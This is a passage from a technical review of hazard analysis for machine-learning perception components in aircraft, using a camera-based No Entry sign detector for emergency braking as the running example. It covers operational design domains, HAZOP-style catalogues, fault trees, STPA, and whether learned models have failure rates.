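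Omissions are easier to see in a HAZOP than in an ODD table. If nobody finds a meaning for a combination of guide word and parameter, the HAZOP shows an empty cell. When developers leave an attribute out of an ODD table, they assume that it has no effect on the system. The invented table has no row for faded paint, which amounts to assuming that worn signs do not matter. Werner and colleagues require developers to validate such assumptions, but someone has to notice them first.

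Werner and colleagues find the attributes by starting from descriptions of how people will use the system, including scenarios in which it leaves its intended conditions. They then consult standards for the application and ask subject experts. For the component's ODD, developers also decide whether each attribute is a physical range or something that mainly affects how often different data occur. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can be subjective.

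The method was tried on a collision-avoidance system in which neural networks compress a large table of advice to pilots. The resulting operational design domain (ODD) is reportedly more detailed than earlier ones for the same application. However, this system has no camera, and the greater detail is not evidence that the additional attributes cause errors.

Kaakai and Adibhatla (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, also start from data. They propose dimensions for describing each parameter of the operational design domain and categories for the data that a component may encounter in operation. Developers of self-driving cars, by contrast, usually build the domain from scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing at night. The paper links its categories to requirements for the model, possible effects on the model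 and on higher levels of the system, and choices of system architecture. A list made this way would connect a troublesome input to its possible effects, a step that CV-HAZOP leaves to the user.

Runway images provide an example of an ODD that needed correction. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset for training detectors to find runways during approach and landing. Most of its images are synthetic, and the rest come from real landing footage labelled by hand. The ODD included a cone of aircraft positions in front of the runway, from which the developers sampled viewpoints.

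*LARD 2.0* (2026) criticises this sampling for producing unrealistic landings, which made it hard to judge how a model would perform in operation. The new version narrows the cone and divides it into segments. It also extends the ODD to airports with several runways, a case for which the paper found no clear definition in the literature.

The first change removes viewpoints that an aircraft would not normally have. These would add catalogue entries that take effort without improving safety. The second change adds multiple runways, which an aircraft will encounter. Without them, a catalogue would miss the possibility that a detector finds the wrong runway. CV-HAZOP covers this possibility in general terms, in its entry about similar objects in a regular pattern. But its guide words and parameters do not mention runways, so the analyst would have to recognise parallel runways as an instance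 of that entry.

### Algorithmic hazards by stage of development

CV-HAZOP includes the algorithm as a location, and some of the entries for that location apply to any software. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Qi, Conmy and colleagues, extends HAZOP to a learned model's development process and internal structure. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find a dock.

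The hazard analysis has three separate levels. The system level covers the vehicle's hardware, software and users. The lifecycle level covers data collection, labelling, pre-processing, settings and deployment. The innermost level covers the model's layers or, for a large network, blocks of layers with a common function.

At the two lower levels, Qi and colleagues call a harmful deviation a "latent hazard" because it cannot cause an accident directly. They also redefine some guide words. "Less" means too little data instead of too little fluid, and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. They add five guide words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered).

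The following table rearranges entries from both lists by stage:

| Stage | Deviation | Stated cause | Stated effect | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Wrong label | People make mistakes while labelling | Low prediction accuracy | Qi and colleagues |
| Data | Partial data cleaning | The cleaning is incomplete | Incorrect data ranges | Qi and colleagues |
| Training | Wrong feature extraction | The learning rate is too large | Some units of the network stop responding | Qi and colleagues |
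| Model | Imprecise feature extraction | The network has too few layers | Wrong outputs | Qi and colleagues |
| Model | Wrong feature extraction | Unsuitable settings in a pooling layer, which condenses the image | Loss of information from the image | Qi and colleagues |
| Implementation | A different version of a program starts | A naming error, version error or wrong path | Wrong perception results | CV-HAZOP |
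| Operation | The software takes much longer than expected | None stated | Missing or late results | CV-HAZOP |
| Operation | Attack on the deployed model | Someone adds a calculated disturbance to the input | Loss of robustness | Qi and colleagues |

The two lists complement each other because they emphasise different stages. Qi and colleagues' list is strongest on data, training and model structure, while CV-HAZOP has many entries on timing, calibration and the computer that runs the algorithm. Both address synchronisation. CV-HAZOP includes a process that runs out of step with its input and reuses old data, and Qi and colleagues recommend a common time for data and results. In the braking system, such a fault could make the confirmation logic count the same image several times among its 12 results.

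The lists differ more in what they call a cause. At the system level, Qi and colleagues give misclassification as a possible cause of a crash. At the lifecycle level, they treat low prediction accuracy, which leads to misclassification, as a latent hazard and include labelling mistakes among its causes. CV-HAZOP's final column lists a missed object as the hazard itself, though aircraft engineers would call it a failure mode.

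These labels depend on where each analysis stops, so an analyst who merges the lists cannot simply copy their columns. For the sign detector, a merged chain could read:

- A person labels snow-covered signs incorrectly (cause).
- The model has low accuracy on snow-covered signs (weakness of the model).
- The detector misses a particular sign (failure mode).
- The crew receive no alert and do not know that it is missing (failure condition).

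Low accuracy is a property of the model over many images, present from the end of training, whereas a missed sign is an event at a particular moment. An engineer who put both in a fault tree as separate failures would count one problem twice.

Qi and colleagues use the guide words to look for links between levels. If "no action" appears at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level, the shared word is a reason to check for a causal connection. This finds candidate links with little effort, but it depends on the experts' vocabulary. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that one expert might write "wrong" where another writes "invalid". Their method would then miss the link unless someone judged the words to be similar.

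Qi and colleagues also sketch a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. Experts would have to supply most of the probabilities, and the published values are only illustrative. For a security threat with no cause in the diagram, they suggest that analysts may set the probability to 100%. The resulting figure would assume an attack without estimating how often attacks will happen, so it would not be comparable with a safety objective per flight hour.

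Qi and colleagues also assume that hazards are easier to mitigate at the higher levels, so they allow the analysis to stop before the innermost level if the team has found and mitigated all hazards elsewhere. For the underwater vehicle, a second guidance system based on sound might compensate for camera errors. Aircraft developers could use a similar backup, but they would still have to justify the assurance level and performance of the learned item, so they might still need the algorithmic entries after the backup has reduced the danger.

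### Scenarios from incident reports

Guide words and ODD tables depend on what experts can imagine. Incident reports are another source of entries because they record combinations of circumstances that have occurred. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. Each record includes fixed categories, such as weather, light, flight phase and human factors, along with a written account and an outcome.

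In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate new scenarios in this form. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as "flight crew took evasive action", and can add conditions. The model fills in the categories and writes a narrative. The tool then links the scenario to the most similar real reports so the analyst can compare them.

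The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 reports, kept the 9,964 that had an outcome and set aside 1,993 of those for testing. They compared three small language models, each with and without fine-tuning (further training on 1,000 examples) and with either zero or three sample reports in the prompt. Each of the 12 configurations produced 200 scenarios, 20 for each of ten outcomes. The table gives the share that were invalid because they broke the required format, used a disallowed category or did not match the requested outcome.

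| Configuration | Llama | Ministral | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, no sample reports | 4% | 47% | 39% |
| No fine-tuning, three sample reports | 13% | 23% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning, no sample reports | 97% | 98% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning, three sample reports | 12% | 81% | 81% |

According to Mascia and colleagues, sample reports improved average validity by about 52%. Most of that gain came from the fine-tuned Llama model. Without fine-tuning, the samples reduced invalid output only for Ministral and increased it for the other two models.

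A valid scenario can still be nonsense, so the researchers also measured how closely each one resembled a real report. For the categories, they used the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the proportion of distinct values that two reports share, so identical sets of values have a distance of 0. Scenarios from Llama without fine-tuning had an average distance of 0.80 from the nearest test report when the model received no samples, and 0.54 when it received three. The researchers preferred the three-sample configuration, although it produced invalid output more often. A fine-tuned version reached 0.44, but only five of its 200 scenarios were valid.

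On this measure, the preferred configuration did not differ significantly from older search and causal methods, all of which outperformed random selection. The researchers therefore built a second version in which an evolutionary search chooses the categories and the language model writes only the narrative. This removed invalid categories and reduced the standard deviation of the narrative's similarity scores from 0.12 to 0.02.

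The search scores each scenario's plausibility using past reports. For each group size, it calculates the fraction of the scenario's groups of causes that have occurred together with the chosen outcome in at least one report, then adds the fractions. Suppose a scenario has two causes, low sun and a distracted crew. If past reports contain each cause with the outcome but never both together, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1. If one report contains both with the outcome, the score is 2/2 + 1/1 = 2.

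The maximum score equals the number of causes, so analysts should not compare raw scores between scenarios of different length. The paper also wrongly equates the sum with the fraction of all groups that have a precedent. In the first case above, that fraction is 2/3, not 1. Neither form of the score measures frequency, because one precedent counts as much as a thousand.

Mascia and colleagues limit the tool to producing candidate scenarios for operational hazard analysis, which concerns combinations of weather, traffic and human behaviour. It does not classify severity, estimate likelihood, replace the functional hazard assessment or earn credit towards certification. Qualified analysts must review every scenario. A "novel" scenario is a new combination of known factors, not a previously unknown failure mode.

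The data also under-represent catastrophic events, because people can report only what they noticed and survived. The researchers did not ask experts to rate the scenarios, and judging scenarios by their resemblance to past reports penalises realistic events that have not happened yet. They also excluded fields about a second aircraft. This is a serious omission for the braking system, since the danger beyond a No Entry sign may be another aircraft on the runway.

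The reports describe aviation operations in general, not failures of learned components. They could help an analyst judge when the detector matters most, by suggesting that low sun, an unfamiliar airport and a distracted crew occur together, but they could not show how the detector behaves in that situation.

### Connecting scenes to weaknesses in the model

Environmental lists seldom identify the weakness that makes a scene difficult for a particular model. Entry 45 describes how the sun affects an image, but a detector trained on many overexposed images might still work on it. A few CV-HAZOP entries refer to training. In one, a light source in an unexpected position will reduce the detection rate of an algorithm trained on older scenes. The analyst still has to find out which scenes the training data contained.

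Algorithmic lists are too general to show where errors are likely. The entry "wrong label", for example, applies to every supervised model and does not identify the images that people are likely to mislabel. A reviewer who checks randomly chosen labels could find an error rate of 1% and not notice that nearly all the errors concern snow-covered signs.

Putting entries from both kinds of list together produces statements that developers can check. For the sign detector, they might include:

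| Environmental hazard | Algorithmic hazard | Possible combination |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun overexposes part of the image | Faulty data cleaning | The cleaning step deletes overexposed images as defective, so the model never trains on them |
| A distant sign covers only a few pixels | Unsuitable pooling settings | The network discards the detail that distinguishes the sign |
| Similar signs stand in a row | Incomplete labelling rules | The rules do not state which sign applies to the aircraft's own taxiway |
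| Fog hides the sign until the aircraft is close | Slow software | The system confirms the sign after the aircraft has lost the room to stop |

The fault in the first combination is a cleaning rule that treats low sun, a condition inside the ODD, as a defect in the data. Someone who looked at only one of the lists would miss it, because deleting damaged images is good practice and low sun is an ordinary condition.

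Checking every pair of environmental and algorithmic entries quickly becomes impractical. If 289 environmental entries applied to the detector, as they did to stereo vision, and developers had 20 algorithmic entries, there would be 5,780 pairs. A team could reduce the work by asking five questions about each scene, one for each stage of development: whether the data include it, whether cleaning preserves it, whether people label it consistently, whether the model can represent it and whether the installed system can process it in time. That would require 1,445 answers, many of them the same for related scenes.

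## From catalogue entry to failure mode to effect on the aircraft

To connect a catalogue entry to the aircraft, an analyst follows it through seven stages. For low sun and the emergency braking system, they are:

1. Catalogue entry: the sun is low and ahead of the aircraft.
2. Change in the input or the model: overexposed pixels cover the No Entry sign in the image.
3. Error in one output: the detector reports no sign in that image.
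4. Error after post-processing: fewer than six of 12 results are detections, so the confirmation logic does not confirm the sign.
5. Failure mode of the machine-learning component: it does not report the sign while the aircraft still has room to stop.
6. Failure condition: the crew receive no alert when they need one.
7. Severity: minor.

Pai derives the threshold of six detections from the safety objective. Each step in the chain is a claim that needs its own evidence, and the chain may stop at any step. If tests show that the detector still works on overexposed images, the analyst records the result and takes the entry no further. The record remains useful because the entry may need to be reassessed if the camera is replaced or the model is retrained.

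### Evidence for the links

To show that a scene changes the input, engineers need images recorded by the camera that will fly. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, suggests measuring brightness, contrast and entropy, which indicates how much texture an image contains. It notes that engineers can measure parts of an image separately, which suits a detector looking for a small object. An image may have an acceptable average brightness and still be white around the sign. The report also warns that brightening a dark image may not restore the missing detail. Camera specialists can judge whether a scene changes the input, but pilots and airport staff are better placed to judge whether it occurs on real taxi routes.

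For an algorithmic hazard, the change is in the model, and the evidence comes from development records. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a project in which outside contractors label runway images following precise instructions and reviewers check a random sample of each batch. For the sign detector, reviewers would also need to check a separate sample of snow-covered signs.

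The developers should not be the only judges of their own work, even though they know the model best. The same paper proposes that an internal certification team, or engineers designated by the FAA, approve each data collection campaign and then run the finished model on separate certification data.

Tests on labelled images can show whether a changed input leads to wrong outputs. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports results for different lighting conditions. Its hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown, using a published neural network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from simulated camera images. A version of the network trained only on afternoon images had a squared-error score of 3.3 on afternoon test images and 68.9 on night images.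 A version trained on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images scored 15.7 at night and 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions.

These results link darkness to larger errors. A version trained only on night images still scored 21.6 at night, so a lack of night images in training does not explain the whole difference. However, all the images came from one simulated aircraft type on one simulated runway. The score is also an average over many images, so it does not show how often an estimate was wrong enough to endanger the aircraft.

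To find out whether errors survive post-processing, testers need image sequences in their original order. Cima and colleagues distinguish between isolated and persistent errors. When an error is isolated, changing a single pixel restores the right answer, and the next image is no more likely than usual to produce an error. An error may persist because the scene is of a kind that was rare in the training data or is inherently difficult for the model. The confirmation logic tolerates six missed detections in a set of 12, so it handles isolated errors easily, but snow on a sign affects every image in the set and can make it fail. Two conditions with the same error rate per image can therefore have very different effects on the aircraft.

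Whether an unconfirmed set counts as a component failure depends on the aircraft's speed. With Pai's figures, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots has about 1.2 seconds to find and confirm the sign. If the 12 images take up that time, there is no time for a second set. At 10 metres per second, or about 19 knots, the aircraft covers 30 metres while the pilot reacts and about 8 while it brakes. That leaves 47 of the 85 metres, or 4.7 seconds, enough for three complete sets. Systems engineers have to judge this link, because the detector's developers do not normally have the braking and reaction data.

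The remaining links depend on the rest of the aircraft. Safety engineers use the fault tree to judge the link to the failure condition. The experts who carry out the functional hazard assessment judge the severity, and the authority must accept their reasoning. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, likewise calls for statistical analysis of both the network and the behaviour of the aircraft system around it, in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

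The severity of a failure mode can depend on how the system is used. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes three versions of a system that reads airport signs. The version for the pilots' electronic flight bag can have assurance level D, and the version that acts as a safety monitor can have level C. If the output contributes directly to autonomous control of the aircraft, the system may need level B or A, depending on the aircraft category. A manufacturer that adapts a detector for another use might be able to keep its evidence about images and detections, but would have to reassess the failure conditions and their severity.

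### The chain applied to the braking system

The following table is an illustration, and tests would have to confirm each chain before a manufacturer could rely on it. Every failure condition in the table is minor under the system's published assessment.

| Catalogue entry | Change in the input or model | Error in one image | After the confirmation logic | Failure mode of the component | Failure condition |
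|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | Overexposed pixels cover the sign | Missed sign | Too few detections while the sun is in view | Missed sign | Missing alert |
| Snow on half the sign | The white bar merges with the snow | Missed sign | Too few detections in every set | Missed sign | Missing alert |
| Worn paint | The red fades and the contrast falls | Missed sign, except at close range | Enough detections, but too late | Late confirmation | Missing alert |
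| A similar-looking road sign beside the taxiway | The image contains another red disc with a white bar | False detection | Enough detections | False confirmation | False alert |
| Training images of snow-covered signs labelled "no sign" | The model learns to ignore such signs | Missed sign in snow | Too few detections | Missed sign | Missing alert |
| Training images of other red signs labelled "No Entry" | The model learns too broad a category | False detection | Enough detections | False confirmation | False alert |
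| Reduced numerical precision | Rounding shifts the detector's scores | Missed or false detection in borderline images | Usually no error, unless many borderline images fall in one set | Missed sign or false confirmation | Missing or false alert |

Mislabelled training images have two rows because the failure mode depends on which way the label is wrong. Reduced precision can also cause either failure mode, depending on whether rounding lowers the score of a faint sign or raises the score of another object. Low sun, snow, wrong labels and rounding can each cause the same failure mode, a missed sign.

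An analyst who knows only that the detector misses signs cannot tell which remedy will work. Examining more images before deciding could reduce the effect of isolated errors caused by rounding, but it would do little for a sign half covered in snow, which looks much the same in every image. Correcting the labels may help with misses caused by snow but not with those caused by the sun.

Engineers can check the precision entry by running the same images through the detector before and after it is converted for the aircraft's hardware and comparing the decisions. Suppose the conversion changes 20 of 10,000 decisions. The average error rate moves by at most 0.2 percentage points, but if seven of the 20 are new missed detections in a single set of 12 images, the system no longer confirms that sign. Paul and colleagues recommend verifying a network after training and optimisation, and again on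 the target platform or a suitable substitute. For the braking system, the second check should include complete image sequences.

The fault tree can use a single probability for missed signs, whatever their cause, instead of one for each row. Tests on data that represent the operational design domain can provide this estimate. The mapping shows which conditions those data must contain, and engineers can use it to look for causes if the estimate is too high.

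### Loss or malfunction

The safety assessment of the braking system comes from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. They adapted the process to learned models, whose performance varies and which offer lower integrity. As Pai summarises it, their functional hazard assessment includes two failure conditions of the alert:

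- Loss of the alert, with the crew unaware.
- Malfunction of the alert.

Both are minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The events that the system helps to prevent could be much worse, such as the aircraft entering a taxiway from the wrong end or rolling onto a road. The low severity reflects the assumption that pilots will normally see the sign themselves.

In Dmitriev and colleagues' fault tree, missed detections lead to loss of the alert. Dmitriev and colleagues place the confirmation logic in the braking controller and call it tracking, so the immediate cause of the loss is the controller's failure to track signs. Pai moves the logic into the machine-learning component. This changes which item has the failure mode and which team must meet the corresponding limit, but not how the equipment works.

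Pai also divides malfunction of the alert into two mutually exclusive states, a false alert and a missing alert. The 2024 hazard assessment classified only the false alert as a malfunction, and its fault tree treated a missing alert as equivalent to loss of the function. Pai argues that this is wrong because an alert can be missing while the braking system and the flight warning system are both running and available.

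His revised fault tree has this structure:

- Top event: the alert malfunctions, either because it is missing when needed or because the crew receive it when it is not needed.
  - The flight warning system's indication malfunctions.
  - The braking controller malfunctions.
    - The machine-learning component misses a sign or falsely confirms one.
  - Other hardware fails at random.

Any of these causes can compromise the alert because the design has a single channel with no backup. As is usual, the tree omits errors in conventional software, but it includes insufficient performance by the machine-learning component.

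A missing alert and an unannounced loss look the same to the crew, and both are minor conditions with the same target. The correction still affects the design and the calculation, not just the name.

A dead processor or power supply causes a loss of function. The system can detect many such faults by testing itself, and a second unit can take over. When the detector misses a snow-covered sign, a self-test finds no fault because every part is running. A second unit running the same frozen model on the same image would miss the sign too. An engineer who classifies the missed sign as a loss of function may therefore choose safeguards that do not address it.

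Missing and false alerts belong to one failure condition and must share its target, which changes the calculation. Suppose missing alerts have a probability of 7 × 10⁻⁴ per flight hour and false alerts 6 × 10⁻⁴. If an analyst assigns missing alerts to loss and false alerts to malfunction, each probability is below the target of 10⁻³. If both are malfunctions, their probabilities add up to 1.3 × 10⁻³, which exceeds the target.

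Pai keeps the earlier probability budgets so that readers can compare the two assessments. The component's limit therefore stays at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation after his correction. He works out requirements only for the missing alert. He assumes that the scene contains nothing the detector could mistake for a No Entry sign, which excludes the similar-looking road sign in the table above. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic until the method also covers false detections.

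He also assumes that the camera works normally and captures the scene faithfully. It is unclear whether this allows for low sun, since a working camera can still produce an overexposed image. A manufacturer using his method would have to settle that before counting low sun among the causes of a missed sign.

### Visual landing and traffic detection

EASA and Daedalean had already worked through two cases together. The first project, which ended in 2020, examined a neural network that guides landing from camera images. According to Cima and colleagues, it considered how a safety assessment could incorporate bounds on a network's average error, together with monitoring and filtering. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, examined a network that detects other aircraft in flight. In both designs, the network processes one image at a time and conventional software combines the results, much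 like the detector and confirmation logic in the braking system.

The traffic assessment lists failure conditions according to what the crew know and whether another aircraft poses a threat:

| Failure condition | Without a threat | With a threat |
|---|---|---|
| The system is lost and warns the crew | Minor | No separate entry |
| The system is lost and does not warn the crew | Major | Hazardous |
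| The guidance is wrong and nobody warns the crew | Major | Hazardous |
| On an autonomous aircraft, traffic alerts are lost and a higher-level system knows | Minor | Hazardous |
| On an autonomous aircraft, traffic alerts are lost and no higher-level system knows | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

An unannounced loss and undetected wrong guidance have the same severity here, just as loss and malfunction do in the braking assessment. Severity depends more on whether the crew know about the problem. If the system announces its failure, they can follow a procedure and search for traffic more carefully.

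Dividing the conditions by whether a threat is present also clarifies the braking case. A loss of the alert can begin while the aircraft is parked and may do no harm for hours. A missing alert, by definition, occurs when the aircraft is approaching a No Entry sign, so it corresponds more closely to the column with a threat. In a system with more severe failure conditions, an analyst who treated missing alerts as ordinary losses might understate their severity.

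These classifications depend on assumptions that Cima and colleagues list beside them. They do not rely on air traffic control to notice a potential collision, because it may not be available, but they do assume that pilots look for traffic as carefully as they would without the system. On an autonomous aircraft, where no pilot is looking, the two severities of an unannounced loss rise from major and hazardous to hazardous and catastrophic. A system that leads pilots to relax their lookout could move the actual risk in the same direction, and the classifications in the table would not reflect the change.

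One failure condition can occur even when the network detects other aircraft correctly. The system is supposed to suppress alerts below 300 feet. If it doesn't, aircraft on the ground may trigger unwanted alerts during take-off or landing. Cima and colleagues classify this as major because it adds to the crew's workload at a critical time. An analyst is therefore more likely to find this condition by examining the function in each flight phase than by looking for network errors.

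Daedalean has kept its analysis of tracking and full system integration confidential, so the published traffic case describes image conditions and failure conditions in detail but omits the calculations that connect them. The braking assessment covers fewer failure conditions but includes more of these calculations.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* reports that a functional hazard assessment and fault tree analysis for another runway detector gave assurance level C and a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. A per-approach figure suits a component that an aircraft uses once per flight, but engineers would have to convert it before comparing it with a target per flight hour.

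### How a filter changes the failure mode

The same catalogue entry can cause either a malfunction or a loss of function, depending on the design around the model. Paul and colleagues' runway alignment system has three cameras, each with a perception unit that contains a neural network and an input filter. The filter blocks images that differ too much from those used in training. Paul and colleagues follow two causes through the system:

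| Cause | Result at the network | Result for the perception units | Result for the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, tilt or stretching that the training data did not include | Wrong position or heading | Misleading correction data | Incorrect steering |
| A change in the inputs over time, such as a new sensor calibration | The filter blocks the image, so the network gives no output | Correction data lost | Steering lost |

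Paul and colleagues use "failure condition" at all three levels, though in certification terms the problems inside the perception units are failure modes. They classify both effects on the aircraft as catastrophic, because either could prevent a safe landing. The filter therefore does not reduce the severity in this design, but it does mean that the next system receives missing data instead of plausible wrong data, which are harder to recognise.

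A further requirement is that the flight management system, which uses the outputs of the three perception units, must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This would not catch an error that the units share. If they contain the same network and all perform badly at night, their outputs may agree and still be wrong.

A filter in the braking system could reject images in which snow hides too much detail, and the system could then notify the crew that the alert is unavailable. An announced loss, unlike a missing alert, would give the pilots a reason to look for signs more carefully. But the filter would have to detect the problem, and a half-covered sign may look like any other object in a snowy scene.

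Cima and colleagues raise a more general objection to relying on monitors. If recognising danger is as hard as the original task, the monitor may need to be as complex as the model it checks. They suggest that engineers would often do better to put that complexity into the original system. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, however frequent, and would not make the system perform its function.

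### Unsafe control without a failed part

The tables so far start with something going wrong in one place and trace its effects. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process and the commands and feedback that pass between controller and process. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe, then look for scenarios that would produce each one.

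The analysis could begin like this for the braking signal, again as an illustration:

| Unsafe control | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a necessary command | The aircraft approaches a No Entry sign and the system does not brake |
| The controller gives a command that causes danger | The system stops the aircraft on a runway that another aircraft is about to use |
| The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The system begins to brake after the aircraft has passed the sign |
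| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The system releases the brakes when the sign leaves the camera's view, although the aircraft is still moving |

The first and third examples could come from the missed sign and late confirmation in the earlier table. The other two can occur without a failed part or a wrong detection. When the aircraft is very close to a sign at the side of the taxiway, the sign may leave the image. The detector correctly reports no sign, and if the controller brakes only while it receives detections, it releases the brakes. Each part may meet its own requirement, but nobody required the controller to keep the sign in memory until the aircraft had stopped.

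Stopping on a runway shows why the command itself needs analysis. Cima and colleagues point out that standing still may not be the safest state there, even though braking seems safe for a taxiing aircraft. If the pilot also sees the danger and applies power to clear the runway, the pilot and the braking system work against each other. A list of detector failures would include the false confirmation that started the braking but not the conflict that followed.

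An STPA diagram includes the pilots as controllers with their own understanding of the situation. After months of reliable alerts, they might treat silence as evidence that there is no sign ahead. If the system then missed a sign, the pilots might miss it too, even though their lookout was supposed to compensate for missed alerts. Frequent false alerts could instead teach them to ignore correct ones. The hazard assessment records the pilots' lookout as an assumption, whereas STPA prompts the analyst to ask what might weaken it.

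Safeguards can introduce new interactions. Cima and colleagues take the control view of a monitor that switches from a complex function to a simpler backup. The monitor, switch and backup form a larger control system with the original function, and that system may be harder to prove safe. The changeover may produce behaviour that none of the parts would show alone.

STPA does not produce probabilities, so it cannot show that a failure condition meets a numerical target. It is also unlikely to reveal conflicts with anything the analyst leaves out of the diagram, such as service vehicles or traffic on the runway. For certification, engineers still have to turn each scenario into a requirement or a failure condition and classify its severity.

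Pai's assessment covers only the alert, not emergency braking. If a manufacturer added emergency braking, the road sign that causes a false alert in the earlier table could also make the aircraft stop without warning. The catalogue entry, image, false detections and false confirmation would be the same, but the failure condition would be unintended braking, and the experts could not assume its severity was still minor.

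## Whether a learned model has failure modes and failure rates

Pai's fault tree for the braking system assigns a probability to a missed sign, as if the sign detector were a part that sometimes breaks. Engineers disagree about whether this is legitimate. Pai (August 2023) raised the question on the System Safety mailing list in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*. At the time, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, was drafting ARP6983, a guidance document for aircraft products that contain machine learning. The committee was discussing whether a trained model, and the component that contains it, has failure modes and failure rates. Pai reported that opinion had divided just as it had over conventional software.

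Pai also accused EASA of contradicting its own position that software has neither failure modes nor a failure rate. The agency's draft guidance, published for comment that February, accepted both for models (EASA, 2023).

A failure mode is a way an item's output can go wrong, and a failure rate is how often the item fails, usually per hour. An engineer can therefore accept that a learned model has failure modes but reject a failure rate for it.

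### The case against a failure rate

The argument has four premises:

1. A frozen model is deterministic, because its parameters no longer change.
2. The same input therefore always gives the same output, whether right or wrong.
3. A wrong output is therefore a design error, already present when the model enters service.
4. Aviation assigns no failure rate to design errors.

It follows that a model should have no failure rate.

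In his 2025 paper, Pai accepts the first two premises. The braking system's detector is also stateless, meaning its output depends only on the current image, so restarting it changes nothing. Hardware, by contrast, can fail at random, so two identical sensors in identical conditions can break at different times.

The third premise fits the usual definition of a systematic failure. IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, defines this as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. Better training images might help the detector with snow-covered signs, but a new processor will not.

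However, "design error" suggests a mistake that someone could have found and corrected, and some wrong outputs do not result from such a mistake. EASA distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with suitable data, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. If snow hides so much of a sign that the image could equally show something else, more training will not remove the ambiguity. The developers could fit a better camera or exclude such signs from the operational design domain (ODD). Both are design changes, so the failure is still systematic, even if nobody made a mistake.

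The fourth premise describes the practice of relying on development assurance for conventional software. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 2 (2024), adds that probability calculations usually cover only the reliability of the program's inputs and of the hardware that runs it. This is a convention about what to calculate, and a program with an error can still have a long-run failure frequency.

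### The case for a failure probability

A deterministic item can have a failure probability if its inputs vary. Suppose a printed table of 1,000 numbers contains three misprints. Anyone who looks up a misprinted entry gets the same wrong number every time. But if people choose entries at random, with each entry equally likely, a lookup has a 0.3% probability of giving a wrong number.

Pai defines the failure probability of a model in the same way. Let p(x) be the probability that input x occurs, and let w(x) equal 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then:

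Failure probability = Σ w(x) · p(x), summed over all inputs x

The engineer adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong. The sum is the long-run share of wrong outputs when inputs are drawn at random from p. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.

As an invented example, suppose only five different images of a No Entry sign could ever reach the detector, and it misses the sign in two of them:

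| Image | Output | Probability at a mild airport | Probability at a snowy airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | Right | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Overcast | Right | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fog | Right | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Low sun | Wrong | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Snow on half the sign | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| **Failure probability** | | **0.09** | **0.26** |

The same model has a failure probability of 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09 at the mild airport and 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26 at the snowy one. The failure probability therefore depends on both the model and its operating conditions, and a manufacturer that quotes a probability without the conditions has not given a usable figure.

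The sum gives a probability per input, not a rate per hour. If a detector processes ten images a second, all containing signs, and has a failure probability of 0.01, it will produce an average of 360 wrong outputs an hour. These errors might not cause any missed alerts, because the confirmation logic tolerates scattered misses. To get a figure per flight, engineers must also consider how often the aircraft meets a sign and how errors cluster, since successive images from one camera are correlated.

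### Why it equals the generalisation error

Machine-learning engineers already estimate generalisation error, which is closely related to failure rate. It is a model's expected loss on new inputs from its operating distribution. Under zero-one loss, a wrong output counts as 1 and a right output as 0, whatever the size of the mistake.

Pai proves that, for a model that sorts inputs into two classes, the generalisation error under zero-one loss is exactly the failure probability. Let y be the correct answer and p(x, y) the probability that input x occurs with answer y. The proof is short:

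1. By definition, the generalisation error is the sum of loss × p(x, y) over all pairs of x and y.
2. Under zero-one loss, the loss is w(x), so the sum becomes Σ w(x) · p(x, y).
3. For each x, adding p(x, y) over all answers y gives p(x).
4. The sum is therefore Σ w(x) · p(x), which is the failure probability.

In the example, the generalisation error at the mild airport is 1 × 0.06 + 1 × 0.03 + 0 × 0.91 = 0.09, the same as before.

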